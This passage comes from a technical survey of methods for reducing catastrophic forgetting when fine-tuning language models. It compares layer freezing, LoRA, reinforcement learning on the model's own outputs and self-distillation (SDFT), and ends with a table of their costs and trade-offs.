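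The best choice of layers also depends on the model. In the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, training only the attention weights still caused forgetting, and preventing it required training just one type of attention matrix. Freezing weights is useful when the goal is to teach a new format or style and the facts in the training text don't matter.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA adds a correction of limited rank to each weight matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices with 32,000 entries in total, while a full correction would have a million. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) repeats a widely cited claim by Biderman and colleagues (2024) that LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but reports that the remaining forgetting is serious enough to need a further penalty.

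Recent results disagree:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6 percent with LoRA and 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning. Final accuracy across the tasks was nevertheless lower with LoRA, at 59.5 percent compared with 64.5.
- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting with the two methods. It suggests that LoRA's advantage appears when the new material, such as code, is further from what the model can already do.
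- In the 205-million-weight model that Marek and colleagues trained on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, and a different rate might have suited LoRA better. The comparison by Kaplan and colleagues is more relevant to facts, since both methods learned about 95 percent of the new ones. LoRA had a small benefit, keeping 5 percentage points more of the old facts at rank 64 and 3 points more at rank 16.

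Limiting the rank doesn't exclude the most harmful directions. In OLMo 2, Palit and colleagues restored much of the lost recall by removing one rank-one piece from the change in each weight matrix, and even a rank-one LoRA update can contain such a piece. A higher rank may not help much either. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) reports that trained adapters concentrate their changes in far fewer directions than their rank allows, and proposes a loss term that spreads the changes more widely.

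### Training on the model's own outputs

Changing the training text can reduce forgetting without adding a penalty term to the loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested each on six general benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

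In reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the model writes the training text, and training can also make wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the science questions. The model forgot little when trained on its own fresh answers and more when trained on outside text, whether or not training also made wrong answers less likely.

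Suppose a model gives one acceptable answer 50% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 40%. Keeping only the acceptable answers preserves their five-to-one ratio. This new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the old one, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution containing only acceptable answers is closer. If outside text always gives the rarer acceptable answer, its divergence from the old distribution is 2.3.

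In a small image network, this divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 percent for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it explained 71 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers it trains on, not from the algorithm.

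Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, reached the same conclusion by teaching a 3-billion-weight model to solve jigsaw puzzles, which it could not do before. They tracked one of the model's old skills, the ability to find an object in a picture from a description.

| Training material | Steps | Puzzles solved | Old skill (88.8% before) |
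|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 200 | 53% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2% |
| Correct reasoning saved from reinforcement learning | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning itself | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4% |

They explain the results with Ren's decomposition. Answers without reasoning had the largest kernel values with the old material, so training on them changed the model's predictions on that material most. GPT-4o's reasoning had smaller kernel values but used wording to which the model assigned low probability, while the saved reasoning used wording that already had moderate probability.

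For a single unknown fact, though, little of this freedom to choose among acceptable answers remains. If the only right country starts with a probability of 0.001, any distribution that always gives the right answer has a divergence of at least 6.9. Reinforcement learning also can't reward the right answer if the model never produces it.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by putting the information in the prompt. Their method, SDFT, uses the same model as a teacher, which is given the question and an example answer, and as a student, which is given only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The teacher supplies the new behavior in a form close to what the model would have generated anyway, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' copy keeps the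 model near its old behavior.

SDFT was also tested on new facts by teaching Qwen 2.5 7B about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its training data ended. After SDFT, the model answered 89 percent of questions completely correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98 and 80 percent. Forgetting was measured only after training on skills, so the evidence that SDFT preserves old knowledge doesn't come from the experiment with new facts.

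Later experiments narrow the claim. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) repeated the chemistry training with the same model. The average score on six general tests fell by about 6.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 4.5 when the model learned from its own outputs. It fell by only 1.4 points with a method that combined the student's tokens with some of the teacher's. None of the methods caused much forgetting in Qwen3 4B.

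The outputs also have to be recent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion weights on correct answers that each model had written before training began, and the models still forgot a lot. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced the forgetting. Replay can succeed with text generated only once, but that text is varied and meant to preserve the model's general behavior, whereas Chen and colleagues' models generated answers only for the new task.

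A model's own outputs help less when the new material contradicts what it knows. For *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) did 1,200 training runs on two models. Some tasks used arithmetic in base nine or a compass turned by 90 degrees. On these tasks, models learned much more from answers the teacher had written than from their own, with almost no extra forgetting. On most tasks, ordinary fine-tuning taught the models the most, but it also caused more forgetting than most versions of self-distillation did when they taught as much as they could.

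SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the science questions with a 3-billion-weight model, because that model was too weak at learning from examples in its prompt to be a good teacher.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, next-token loss | Text close to the original training data | More text to process | Protection, if the text is a poor match |
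| Replay, KL penalty | A frozen copy and general text, which the model can generate | Running two models on the replay text | Some new learning when capacity is short |
| Self-distillation on the new text | A frozen copy that has learned the format | Running two models on every batch | A little new learning, and probably more for contradictions |
| Weight distance or EWC | The old weights, and for EWC old examples | Storing one or two extra numbers per weight | Much of the new learning, if the penalty is strong |
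| Training attention only | A choice of layers that suits the model | None | Nearly all new facts |
| LoRA | A choice of rank and learning rate | None, and usually less memory | Sometimes accuracy on the new task |
| SDFT | Example answers and a model that learns well from prompts | About 2.5 times the computation | Speed, and some learning of contradictory tasks |
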